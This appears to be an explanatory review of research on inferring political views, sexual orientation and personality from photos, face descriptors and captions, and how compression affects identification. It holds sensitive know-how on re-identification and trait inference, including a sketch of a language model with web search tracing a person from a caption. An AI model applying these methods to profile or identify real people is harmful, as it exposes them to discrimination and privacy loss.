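# Inferring personality and political views from images and descriptions of people, and how much privacy compression removes

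## Identification, trait inference and compression

Identification means working out which person a photograph, written description or online profile belongs to. Trait inference means estimating a characteristic that the person has not stated, such as political orientation or personality, from other data about them. People have always done both by eye, and software now does both too, often using reduced versions of the original records. Websites shrink photographs to thumbnails, face recognition systems store a list of numbers in place of a face, and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, turn pictures into captions. Each reduction discards detail, and the detail that identifies a person may differ from the detail that indicates their political leaning.

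Statisticians who work on the privacy of published databases draw a similar distinction. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, gives the usual definitions. In identity disclosure, an attacker links an unidentified piece of data to the person it came from. In attribute disclosure, the attacker determines a confidential value, such as an income or a diagnosis, with great precision. Trait inference requires less precision and is closer to what the field calls inferential disclosure. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) illustrates the term with a woman called Alice. If a dataset shows that 99 of 100 people in her postal district smoke, an observer can guess that she smokes, and very likely be right, without knowing which record is hers.

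### Two hard cases

Suppose a viewer correctly guesses that a man in an archived street photograph votes conservative, but nobody can name him. The viewer has inferred a trait without identifying him, if identifying him means finding his name. European regulators use a wider meaning. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. In the board's example, a live camera shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. That combination identifies the person on that street, even without a name. By this standard, the man in the archive may well be anonymous today, but he was identifiable while he stood on the street, because a canvasser who made the same guess could have approached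 or avoided him.

One correct guess about how a man votes cannot show that his face revealed it. If 60 of every 100 men of his age in his town vote conservative, a viewer who guessed "conservative" without seeing his photograph would have a 60% chance of being right. For this reason, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, count as disclosure only what the data add to what an observer could already infer from background knowledge. Showing that faces reveal political views requires many guesses, whose accuracy must be compared with that baseline.

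If a face search matches a man to the name Alan Pryce and the searcher learns nothing else, the search has identified him without revealing any trait. Domingo-Ferrer makes the same point about tables, where an attacker may re-identify a record that contains no confidential entry and so learn nothing confidential. In practice, the searcher can usually learn more, because a name leads to other records, such as the electoral roll and old newspaper articles.

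An attacker can sometimes learn a person's traits without identifying them, which matters a good deal for compressed records. For example, an attacker might narrow a photograph down to five men but no further, and all five might belong to the same political party. Domingo-Ferrer counts this as attribute disclosure without re-identification. The five men form an anonymity set, which is the group of people who all fit a record. Bits measure how far the record has narrowed the field. A larger set makes the person harder to name but does not hide whatever its members have in common.

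### From a face to a list of numbers

A face recognition system first finds the face and marks a few points on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and crops the image so that these points fall in standard places. A neural network converts the cropped face into a fixed-length list of numbers called a face descriptor, or embedding, which has between 128 and 2,048 numbers depending on the network. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives the sizes at each step for one common type of system: about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance scene, 12,544 pixels in the aligned face, 512 numbers in the descriptor, and finally a single similarity score. The paper argues for abolishing the technology, but its account of the steps does not depend on that conclusion.

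Nobody tells the network which features to measure. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained theirs at Google on between 100 and 200 million face thumbnails of about 8 million people, arranged in triplets. Each triplet has two photographs of one person (the anchor *a* and the positive *p*) and one of somebody else (the negative *n*). With f(x) for the descriptor of image x, the training aims at

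‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The inequality requires the squared distance between two photographs of the same person to be smaller than the squared distance to a photograph of a different person by at least the margin α, which Schroff and his co-authors set at 0.2. When a triplet violates the inequality, training adjusts the network slightly to shrink the violation. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) describes the ideal result as a list of numbers that is unique to a person and stable across that person's photographs. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, and one may combine skin tone, face width and eye colour.

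Most systems scale every descriptor to length 1 and compare two of them by the cosine of the angle between them, a practice that *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) describes as standard. Identical descriptors have a cosine of 1. The squared distance between two scaled descriptors equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. For example, if descriptors had two numbers instead of 512, two photographs of one man might give (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.96, while a stranger's (−0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0 with the first. The system declares a match when the cosine is above a threshold chosen by the operator. It makes one comparison to check a claimed identity. To identify an unknown person, it searches a database for the nearest descriptor, and it can return a name only if someone has stored one there.

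Trait inference can start from the same numbers. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, took photographs of people who had stated their politics, computed a descriptor of 2,048 numbers for each, and fitted a logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. If the weights in the two-number example were 2 and −1, the descriptor (0.6, 0.8) would give a sum of 0.4, which converts to a 60% probability of being conservative. Fitting the formula means choosing the weights that best reproduce the stated answers. For a trait measured on a scale, a linear regression works the same way but skips the conversion to a probability. A formula with hundreds of weights can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers test it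 on people they left out of the fitting, which is called cross-validation.

The network received no information about anyone's politics, but traits such as age and sex help to tell faces apart, because they differ between people and stay the same from one photograph to the next, and they also correlate with opinions. *Beyond Identity* (2020) points out that if a classifier can predict an attribute from descriptors, they contain information about it, but if the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form too complex for that classifier to use. One failed prediction is therefore a rather weak basis for promising privacy.

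### Measuring how good a guess is

For a trait with two values, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). If every conservative is paired with every liberal, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the method gives the conservative the higher score for conservatism. For example, if two conservatives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two liberals score 0.6 and 0.2, the method puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 75%. Chance gives 50%. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) uses height as a comparison. In a sample of 30 men and 30 women aged 19, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 72% of the time, so height distinguishes men from women with an AUC of about 72%. (The gap is wider in the larger survey behind the sample.) An AUC of 72% does not mean that a method labels 72% of people correctly, because it has to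 label people one at a time, not in pairs with one of each kind.

Studies of identification more often report precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets whom the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who faces 100 anonymous profiles, names 20 and gets 18 right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 18%. Whether anyone can act on a guess depends on precision. The EDPB describes an organisation that infers the salaries of a whole workforce, succeeds for one employee and cannot tell which one; the board does not regard that technique as effective. Precision also falls sharply when a trait is rare. If 100 people in 10,000 belong to a fringe party, and a method flags 90 of them along with a tenth of everybody else, it flags 1,080 people in total, so its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 8%.

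For traits that vary by degree, the appropriate measure is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives the strength of the linear relation between predicted and measured scores. Its square is the share of variance explained, so an r of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance and an r of 0.2 explains 4%. The height example corresponds to an r of about 0.40.

The traits are often the Big Five, the standard model of personality: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (reliability and hard work), extraversion, agreeableness (compassion and politeness) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The scores come from questionnaires. The short questionnaire in *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students* has three statements per trait, such as "I am full of energy" for extraversion. Someone who rates the three extraversion statements 4, 5 and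 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 has an average of 4.0. A method that predicts personality from a face therefore predicts how people describe themselves, and an unreliable questionnaire limits how strongly any method's predictions can correlate with the scores.

### One record in five forms

Lossy compression replaces a record with a shorter one from which nobody can fully restore the original, as when a photo is reduced to a thumbnail or a caption. ZIP compression is lossless, because unpacking the file restores every byte. Obfuscation, such as blurring or pixelating a face, also discards detail, but does so to protect privacy.

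Take a fictional man, Walter Dunn, who is 54 and sells farm supplies. A neighbour photographs him with a phone, and the full photo has 12 million pixels. Software cuts out his head and shrinks it to a thumbnail 7 pixels wide and 10 high. A recognition network turns his face into a descriptor of 512 numbers. A vision-language model writes a caption of 60 words:

> A broad-shouldered man in his fifties with a short grey beard stands beside a dark green pickup truck on a gravel road. He wears a canvas jacket and a cap with a feed company's logo. A brown hunting dog sits at his feet. Behind them are a wooden church, a flagpole and bare fields. He smiles slightly at the camera.

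The last form consists of three tags, "man", "pickup truck" and "hunting dog". For each form, the entries below list the remaining clues that could help someone identify Dunn or guess one of his traits, such as his politics. It would take experiments to measure how well these clues work.

| Form | Can someone still identify him? | Can someone still guess a trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Full photo, 12 million pixels | By his face, or by the truck's number plate and the church | From his face, clothes, truck, dog and surroundings |
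| Thumbnail, 70 pixels | By the pattern of light and dark in his hair, beard and head shape | From rough signs of age and sex |
| Face descriptor, 512 numbers | By a match with a stored descriptor | By a regression on the numbers; the setting is gone |
| Caption, 60 words | By the combination of details; no measurement of his face remains | From the truck, the dog, the cap and the church |
| Three tags | Only among very few candidates | From whatever goes along with trucks and hunting dogs |

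File size is a poor guide to what information survives compression. At four bytes per number, the descriptor takes up 2,048 bytes, compared with about 315 for the caption and 210 for the thumbnail, but Schroff and his co-authors fit a descriptor into 128 bytes. The descriptor keeps the face but loses the truck, the dog and the church, all of which the caption keeps while reducing the face to a grey beard and a slight smile.

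### Who is looking

Who sees a photo, caption or set of tags affects both whether they can identify the person and what they can learn about his traits. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office calls this the "whose hands?" question in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*: the same information can identify a person in one party's hands and be anonymous in another's. A friend of Dunn's would recognise him from the photo and probably from the caption. The tags might be enough if he were the only man in his village who drives a pickup and keeps a hunting dog. The friend has heard Dunn talk about elections for years, so has little need to infer his politics. A stranger couldn't name Dunn even from the full photo, but could form a view of his politics from the photo or caption, and that view may be wrong.

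A recognition system can use the photo or the descriptor, but it can't measure a face from the caption or the tags. To identify Dunn, it also needs a database that includes him, with descriptors from the same network or from one whose descriptors it can convert. Guessing his politics from the descriptor instead requires a collection of other people's faces labelled with their political views.

A language model with web search can start from the words alone. It might look up the feed company, list the places where the company has dealers and search for a wooden church near one of them. A patient person could do all this by hand, so the model mainly reduces the effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification further. The ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the tools of a "motivated intruder", its term for a reasonably competent person who wants to find out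 who a record is about.

Whether a record identifies someone can depend more on what else the observer knows than on the record itself. In the ICO's example, a year of birth may single out one member of a family but nobody in a school class. Outside information also accumulates. If the local paper puts its old photographs online next year, and one shows Dunn with his dog in front of the church, an observer may be able to find his name from the same 60 words.

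## Guessing political orientation from a face

Most of the debate about inferring politics from faces goes back to Kosinski's 2021 study of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A dating website supplied the photographs and profile answers of 977,777 of them. The other 108,018 were American Facebook users who took an online personality test between 2007 and 2012 and volunteered their profile data. Each person contributed one photo, which they had chosen themselves.

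### A million profile photos

Face++, a commercial program, located the face in each picture. Kosinski dropped pictures with several faces or with a face less than 70 pixels wide, cropped the rest tightly to exclude most of the background, and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. He computed the 2,048-number descriptors with VGGFace2, an open-source recognition network trained on 3.3 million photographs of other people. He chose an existing network so that he could measure an existing threat without creating a new one. For the cross-validation, he split the sample into 30 groups and predicted each from the other 29.

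The regression correctly ordered 72% of liberal–conservative pairs among American dating-site users, 71% among Canadians, 70% among Britons and 73% among Facebook users. A more elaborate neural network did not do substantially better, and a much simpler method, which only compares a face's average similarity to liberal faces with its average similarity to conservative faces, did about as well. Weights fitted to the American dating-site users also correctly ordered 68% of pairs in Canada, 67% in Britain and 71% on Facebook, so whatever the regression picked up was not specific to one website.

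Demographics explained part of the accuracy. In the United States, white people, older people and men are more likely to be conservative, and a face shows all three traits. Kosinski therefore recomputed the AUC using only pairs of the same gender and ethnicity who were no more than a year apart in age. The AUC fell by about 3.5 points, to between 65% and 71% depending on the sample. Face++ had estimated these traits from the photos, and its age estimates correlated with stated ages at only 0.65, so people matched on age could really be years apart. But when Kosinski repeated the comparison on 27,023 Facebook photos, using stated ages and genders and a research assistant's ethnicity labels, the AUC was still 71%.

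The personality test, which had 100 questions, allowed him to compare the face with other sources of information about the same Facebook users:

| Basis of the guess | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Face descriptor | 73% |
| Face descriptor, pairs matched on age, gender and ethnicity | 71% |
| Personality test, all five traits | 66% |
| Openness alone | 65% |
| Head pose, expression, glasses and facial hair together | 59% |
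| Head pose alone | 58% |
| Expression alone | 57% |
| Human judges looking at faces (from earlier studies) | 55% |

The comparison with the personality test is less impressive than it looks. A critic points out in the blog post *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* that predictions from faces were more accurate than a test missing its two most political questions. Those questions asked whether the person tends to vote for liberal or for conservative candidates. Kosinski used the answers to help decide who counted as liberal or conservative, so he had to base the personality scores on the other 98 of the 100 questions.

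The 59% figure matters more for the later dispute. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and showed more surprise and less disgust, but these habits explained only a small part of why accuracy reached 73%. Kosinski concluded that the descriptor contained many more cues than the ones he had measured. He wrote that better measurements of more such habits might account for the whole effect, and he did not conclude that liberals and conservatives are born with different faces.

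### What 72% means for one person

Labeling people one at a time requires a cut-off score. If the scores of liberals and conservatives follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 72% corresponds to a gap of 0.83 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If the groups are also equally large, the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, 0.415 standard deviations from each, and about 66% of each group falls on the correct side.

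Even this figure holds only if everyone is either a liberal or a conservative. On the dating site, 27% of users called themselves conservative or very conservative and 23% liberal or very liberal. The rest, about half, did not know (26%), were centrists (17%) or chose something else, such as Green or libertarian. Kosinski left them out, but an attacker with photographs of strangers cannot, because he does not know which people they are. If he labelled every user liberal or conservative, and was right about 66% of the actual liberals and conservatives, only about 33% of his labels would match the users' own descriptions.

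The critique *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* adds that people who announce their politics on a profile may also be the ones whose pictures show it, and treats 72% as an upper limit on accuracy. Kosinski expects that several photos per person, sharper images, clothing and background, or a network trained for this purpose would probably raise the accuracy. He also attributes some of the present error to the labels, since a self-described liberal in Mississippi might pass for a conservative in Massachusetts. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a better system could well exceed 72% accuracy on committed partisans and still do poorly on a random crowd.

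At this level of accuracy, precision is very low for rare views. Suppose that 10% of people hold some view, and that a method is right for 66% of those who hold it and 66% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, it correctly flags 66 of the 100 who hold the view, but it also flags 306 of the other 900 (34%). Only 66 of its 372 positive guesses are correct, or about 18%. Guessing that nobody holds the view would be correct for 90% of people, but would identify none of those who hold it.

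In *Author Note* (2022), a reply to critics of their earlier work on sexual orientation, Kosinski and Wang argue that it is wrong to judge a classifier this way, because an attacker doesn't have to classify everyone and can act only on the people with the highest scores. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay and the AUC is 91%. Of the 100 highest-scoring men, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top 10.

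The argument is sound, but the example depends heavily on the 91%, which required five photographs of each man. At the AUC Kosinski found for politics, a strict cut-off helps less. If 100 of 1,000 people hold a view and the gap is 0.83, a cut-off that flags about 33 people would catch about 12 of the 100 and miss the other 88. Only 37% of the guesses would be correct, though that is nearly four times the rate for people picked at random.

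### Tests on politicians

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) studied portraits that candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had given to the national broadcaster. They sorted the candidates into left and right by party. They excluded those who did not look ethnically European, a small group that leaned heavily to the left, and ended up with 3,288 portraits. They converted the portraits to greyscale because red and blue are the colours of the Danish left and right. They then fine-tuned a general image network for the task, separately for men and women, whereas Kosinski had used a recognition network unchanged. They used 70% of the portraits for fine-tuning, 15% to choose the best version, and 15% to test it.

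The network correctly classified 61% of both the men and the women. These figures are shares of individuals, so they are comparable to the 66% worked out above, not to the 72%. Among members of the Danish parliament, whom the network had never seen, it correctly classified 61% of the women and 57% of the men.

The men's figure was higher at first, at 65%. The researchers then made heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, and found that for men these included the shirt collar. When they cropped the men's portraits again to leave only the face, accuracy dropped to 61%. The test included only a few hundred men, so some of that four-point drop could be chance, but the heat maps also suggest that clothing contributed to the original accuracy. The usual square crop around a face leaves in some clothing and background, so accuracy measured with it may overstate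 how much the face itself reveals.

The candidates the network placed on the right smiled more (r = 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women). The women it placed there also scored slightly higher for attractiveness (r = 0.11), as rated by another network. The ratio of facial width to height, a common stand-in for masculinity, made no difference. Candidates choose their portraits to win votes, though, so a smile in a campaign photo may reflect the campaign more than the person.

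Newer tests are scarce and informal. *I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment* (2026), a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a vision-language model from Anthropic, greyscale face crops of 100 members of the US Congress, half from each party. The model identified the party correctly for 76 of them: 46 of the 50 Republicans but only 30 of the 50 Democrats. Human participants in a 2010 study of Senate candidates were right about 57% of the time. The blogger lists expression, grooming, age and portrait style as possible explanations.

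The model may also have recognised some of the members of Congress and recalled their politics, since their portraits appear all over the web beside their party. The experiment didn't check for this, or match the members by sex or ethnicity, which differ a good deal between the parties. It therefore adds little to the evidence that strangers' faces reveal their political views.

### Grooming, pose and camera habits

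The shirt collars are a small example of a general objection, that a classifier may respond to how people choose to appear in photographs and hardly at all to their facial features. Critics made this objection in most detail against an earlier study by Yilun Wang and Kosinski, who in 2017 applied a similar method to 35,326 dating-site photographs of white Americans and reported that it could distinguish gay from straight people. With one photo per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women, and with five photos it was 91% and 83%. Human judges reached 61% for men and 54% for women.

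Wang and Kosinski observed that gay men in their sample had, on average, narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and that lesbians tended to differ from straight women in the opposite direction. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormones in the womb influence both face shape and sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. Lesbians reported wearing eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and liked how they looked in them, and young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches. Suppose a pair contains one lesbian and one straight woman. Guessing that the lesbian is the one without eyeshadow,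 and tossing a coin if both or neither wear it, is right for 63% of pairs. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raises accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%. Guessing by height, which is hard to change, gives only 51%. However, the comparison covers only women, and the network had done better on men.

Camera angle could explain the differences in jaws and foreheads. A photo taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and one taken from above does the reverse. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians shoot more from the front. Face-recognition networks are designed to ignore such differences but do so imperfectly. The same researchers cite a test in which a simple classifier, given the output of the network Wang and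 Kosinski used, separated smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time and identified the right-facing heads among 576 images without an error.

Kosinski and Wang reply that their method did about as well on Facebook pictures, where people are not looking for a partner. They also argue that the dating photos cannot have been unusually revealing, because human judges did no better on them than other judges did on standardised laboratory photos. The first reply doesn't answer the objection, because people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier experiment cited by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, human judges identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures their friends had posted. The second reply is some evidence against the objection, but only for cues that people notice.

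Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, later tested the method on 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. The AUC was 68% for men and 77% for women, so the method worked again, but this time better on women. Head angle hardly correlated with orientation. When Leuner balanced the groups of men so that equal shares had beards, or equal shares wore glasses, the AUC stayed at about 67%, so neither beards nor glasses alone can explain the result.

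Other findings in the thesis favour the critics. Leuner shrank the photographs to 5 by 5 pixels, which leaves almost nothing of the jawline, and still got 63% for men and 72% for women. The outline of the face was among the worst predictors in the new photographs, although it had been one of the best for Wang and Kosinski and a main reason they appealed to hormones. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked each picture until only a thin border of background remained. The border predicted orientation better than chance, and so did the picture's brightness in the three colour channels alone. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

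These results show that a classifier can get some information about political orientation from presentation and photography alone, but they don't rule out that the shape of the face also contributes.

An experiment with computer-generated faces shows how well a classifier can do without any real difference in sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used 1,002 faces that have no sexual orientation because they don't belong to real people. They asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each face look gay and to make it look straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. Google's model almost never refused, while OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces. Classifiers then told the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, but did no better than chance at telling apart two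 halves of the same group. They could only have learned how the image models depict gay and straight people. When asked directly whether a person was gay, both models consistently declined to answer.

The data that Wang and Kosinski shared are also disputed. On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous psychologist's account of problems with the data, titled *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. According to this account, the shared files do not reproduce the published numbers of participants, and a rerun after shuffling the records gave AUCs below 57%. Gelman had not run the code and thought there could be explanations that nobody had considered. Before sharing the files, Wang and Kosinski had removed some variables and added noise to protect the participants. The question remains open, but the general finding does not depend on these files, because Leuner and Dawei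 Wang used their own photographs.

Gelman had already objected to the research on other grounds. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), he, Mattson and Simpson argue that people signal and recognise sexual orientation within a social setting, and that a study that removes the setting to measure precisely also removes much of what it set out to measure.

### Faces without make-up, jewellery or expression

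To test whether the face itself indicates political orientation, researchers have to photograph people under controlled conditions. Kosinski and colleagues did this with 591 people they recruited at a private American university. The participants removed their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and cleaned their faces with wipes until a fresh wipe came away clean. They pulled back their hair with pins and a headband and put on a black T-shirt. They sat upright in front of a neutral background, looked straight at a camera at a fixed distance and breathed out slowly to relax their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each participant.

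The researchers scored people with five questions about voting and political attitudes instead of sorting them into two groups. This time the descriptor had 256 numbers, and they predicted each participant's score with a linear regression fitted to the other 590 participants.

Age, gender and ethnicity alone predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.23, almost entirely because the women were more liberal. To measure what the face adds, the researchers subtracted the part of each score that these three traits predict and tried to predict the remainder from the descriptor. The correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), so the face explained about 5% of the variance in political views that demographics left unexplained. Demographics and face together gave a correlation of 0.31, which is about 10% of the variance.

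Self-chosen photos from the dating site had given better predictions, with the 72% accuracy corresponding to a correlation of about 0.38, or 14% of the variance, against 0.21 for the standardised faces before any adjustment for demographics. Kosinski and colleagues give two possible reasons for the drop. They had removed most of the self-presentation from the standardised photos, and they had hundreds of faces to learn from instead of hundreds of thousands. Their data cannot separate the two effects, so the drop does not show how much of the original 72% came from grooming and pose.

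They also report that human raters reached a correlation of 0.21, almost as high as the algorithm's. That figure is for the average of 11 raters, and only 145 of the faces had that many ratings. With a single rater the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.10 with eight raters and peaked at 0.21 with 11, then fell to 0.16 with 12 and 0.02 with 13, by which point only 59 faces remained. Averaging cancels out individual errors, so a group may well detect something that a single person cannot, but 0.21 is probably an overestimate.

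A transfer test provides more persuasive evidence. The researchers took a regression fitted to the white participants in the studio and applied it to the official portraits of 3,401 members of parliament and Congress. Its predictions correlated with the politicians' parties at 0.13 overall, 0.15 in the United States and Canada and 0.08 in Britain. The overall effect is tiny, equivalent to correctly telling which of two politicians from opposing sides is which about 57% of the time. Still, the studio photos used to fit the regression contained no beards, necklaces or campaign smiles, so it could hardly have learned to rely on them. It also worked among men alone, women alone and white politicians alone, so demographics are unlikely to explain the result.

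Photographing participants in a studio answers the simplest form of the self-presentation objection, at least for make-up, beards, jewellery and camera angle. The sample still raises doubts. Participants were 22 years old on average, and most were liberal. Of the 589 who stated a party affiliation, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans. The regression was therefore fitted to only a few dozen conservative faces, all from one university. The researchers argue, plausibly, that such a lopsided sample makes the correlation too low, but it also makes the result depend more on who happened to volunteer.

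The coding of ethnicity is a more serious weakness. Three assistants coded it from the photographs, and the analysis divided people into "Caucasian" and everyone else. The second group, 155 people, could include participants of Chinese, Nigerian and Mexican descent, who differ in appearance and perhaps in politics too. The correlation was still 0.22 when the researchers kept only the 436 white participants. But people of Irish, Greek and Lebanese descent may all count as white, and if such groups differ slightly in both their faces and their voting, a regression could predict political orientation by detecting ancestry.

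Some traces of grooming, such as plucked eyebrows, also remain after a face wipe. The researchers covered small squares of each picture in turn to see how the predictions changed, and the areas that mattered included the eyebrows, the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

### Three ways a face and a view could be connected

Kosinski and colleagues propose three causal pathways between facial appearance and political orientation. In the first, appearance affects psychology. People with large jaws tend to strike others as dominant, and if others treat them that way for years, they may become more dominant and adopt the views that go with it. Looks also affect income and status, which affect politics. In the second, other factors affect both appearance and politics. Twin studies attribute more than half of the variation in facial features and in political orientation to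 genes. Hormones and conditions before birth or in childhood may also influence both. In the third, psychology affects appearance. Liberals smile more intensely, which may leave different wrinkles over time. Conservatives, whom the researchers describe as more self-disciplined, may drink and smoke less and so have healthier skin.

The study tested none of the three pathways. It measured people only once, so it could detect an association but not its direction. Lower-face size was the only visible feature that correlated with politics, with liberals having smaller lower faces (|r| = 0.14). On its own, it predicted political scores with a correlation of 0.11, or about 1% of the variance, and adding it to the descriptor did not improve the prediction. The difference is consistent with the explanation based on dominant-looking jaws, but equally consistent with a genetic or hormonal one. Body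 mass index, which should matter if diet plays a role, did not predict politics, and neither did skin colour. This is only weak evidence against the third pathway, because few habits have had time to affect a person's face by age 22.

In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) place this research in the long history of physiognomy and object to how such studies move from prediction to explanation. A classifier's accuracy shows that two things are correlated in a set of pictures. Researchers often treat it as confirming a theory about why they are correlated, as Wang and Kosinski did with prenatal hormones, although rival theories predict the same accuracy. The objection also applies to the political pathways. To separate them, researchers would need different data, such as photographs of the same people from childhood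 to old age with records of their changing views, or pairs of twins who differ in their politics.

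## Guessing personality from a face

Researchers who guess people's politics from photographs check their guesses against the views those people report. For personality, they may check against people's scores on a questionnaire about themselves, the impressions their faces make on others, or later outcomes such as earnings. They describe all three as predicting personality from faces, but a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

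Suppose two sales trainees, Nora and Paul, fill in a personality questionnaire. Nora averages 4.3 out of 5 for extraversion and Paul 2.7. Nora looks serious in her photograph and Paul grins in his, so nine out of ten strangers pick Paul as the more outgoing. Their manager agrees and gives Paul the big accounts, and a year later he earns more than Nora. If a model ranks Paul above Nora for extraversion, its ranking matches the strangers' impression and the pay but contradicts the questionnaire. An employer who bought the model to find extraverts but checked it only against pay would not notice the mistake.

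### Predicting questionnaire scores

*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) compared photos of people's faces with their answers to a personality questionnaire. The researchers, from two companies and two Moscow universities, recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social network advertisements and offered each a free personality report. Participants answered 75 questions, 15 for each trait, and uploaded photos of themselves facing the camera with a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing careless answers, celebrity pictures, retouched photos and faces showing emotion, the researchers had 31,367 photos of 12,447 people.

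They used two networks. One had learned to tell faces apart from about 2 million photos collected on the web, and converted each greyscale face into a descriptor of 128 numbers. The other learned to convert the descriptor into five trait scores, separately for men and women, from 90% of the participants. The researchers tested it on the remaining 505 men and 740 women, averaging the predictions for all of a person's photos. The correlations between predicted and self-reported scores were:

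| Trait | Men (r) | Women (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The mean correlation is 0.243, which explains about 6% of the variance. Kachur and his co-authors convert this to a 58% chance that the network correctly picks which of two random people has the higher score. The same conversion gives about 62% for conscientiousness in men and 54% for openness in women.

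The results are less impressive for individual scores. Predicted and actual scores differed by an average of 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the trait and sex. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the mean score for everybody gives an average error of only 0.80. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had scaled the predictions to vary as widely as the real scores, which increases a weak predictor's error. But even without that scaling, a correlation of 0.24 would reduce the average error only from 0.80 to about 0.77.

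Age may explain some of the accuracy. The participants were between 18 and 60, conscientiousness tends to rise from the late teens to middle age, and faces show age. Kachur and colleagues trained separate networks for men and women but report no correlations adjusted for age, so part of their best result could come from distinguishing 20-year-olds from 45-year-olds. They acknowledge that angle, slight expressions, remaining make-up and other choices could have influenced the predictions, and that they cannot separate these from the shape of the face. They suggest treating a selfie as behaviour, which may reveal personality as a handshake might.

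### The "Photo Big 5"

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of the method to the job market. Kachur's team had trained this version on 128,453 people. Guenzel's team used it to score the LinkedIn photos of 96,909 people who had completed an MBA at one of 110 leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023 and whose first job afterwards was in the United States. They call these scores the Photo Big 5.

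For each outcome, they fitted a regression that estimates how much the outcome changes with each of the five scores when other recorded characteristics stay the same. The controls included graduation year, race, age, glasses, facial expression, the blurriness of the photo and the probability that someone had retouched it. Another algorithm rated attractiveness, which they also controlled for. Except when predicting the rank of the school, they compared graduates of the same school. They then combined each person's five scores, using the regression's own weights, and compared the top fifth of graduates with the bottom fifth:

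| Outcome | Gap for men | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
| Pay in first job after the MBA | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay growth to the fifth year | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time with first employer | 0.9 years (20%) | 1.5 years (37%) |

With graduation year as the only control, the gaps in first pay were 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. For comparison, after all the controls, Black men earned 3.5% less than white men, and Black women earned 7.3% less than white women. Graduates with higher conscientiousness scores tended to attend better-ranked schools, and those with higher extraversion scores tended to have higher first pay. In a 2026 version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Guenzel and colleagues add that people tend to enter occupations that value their photo-based traits, and earn more when their traits match the occupation.

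The scores were only weakly related to academic ability. Among 1,374 students for whom the researchers had grades and admission test results, the average absolute correlation between the scores and these measures was 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. Adding grades and test results to the pay regression hardly changed the gap.

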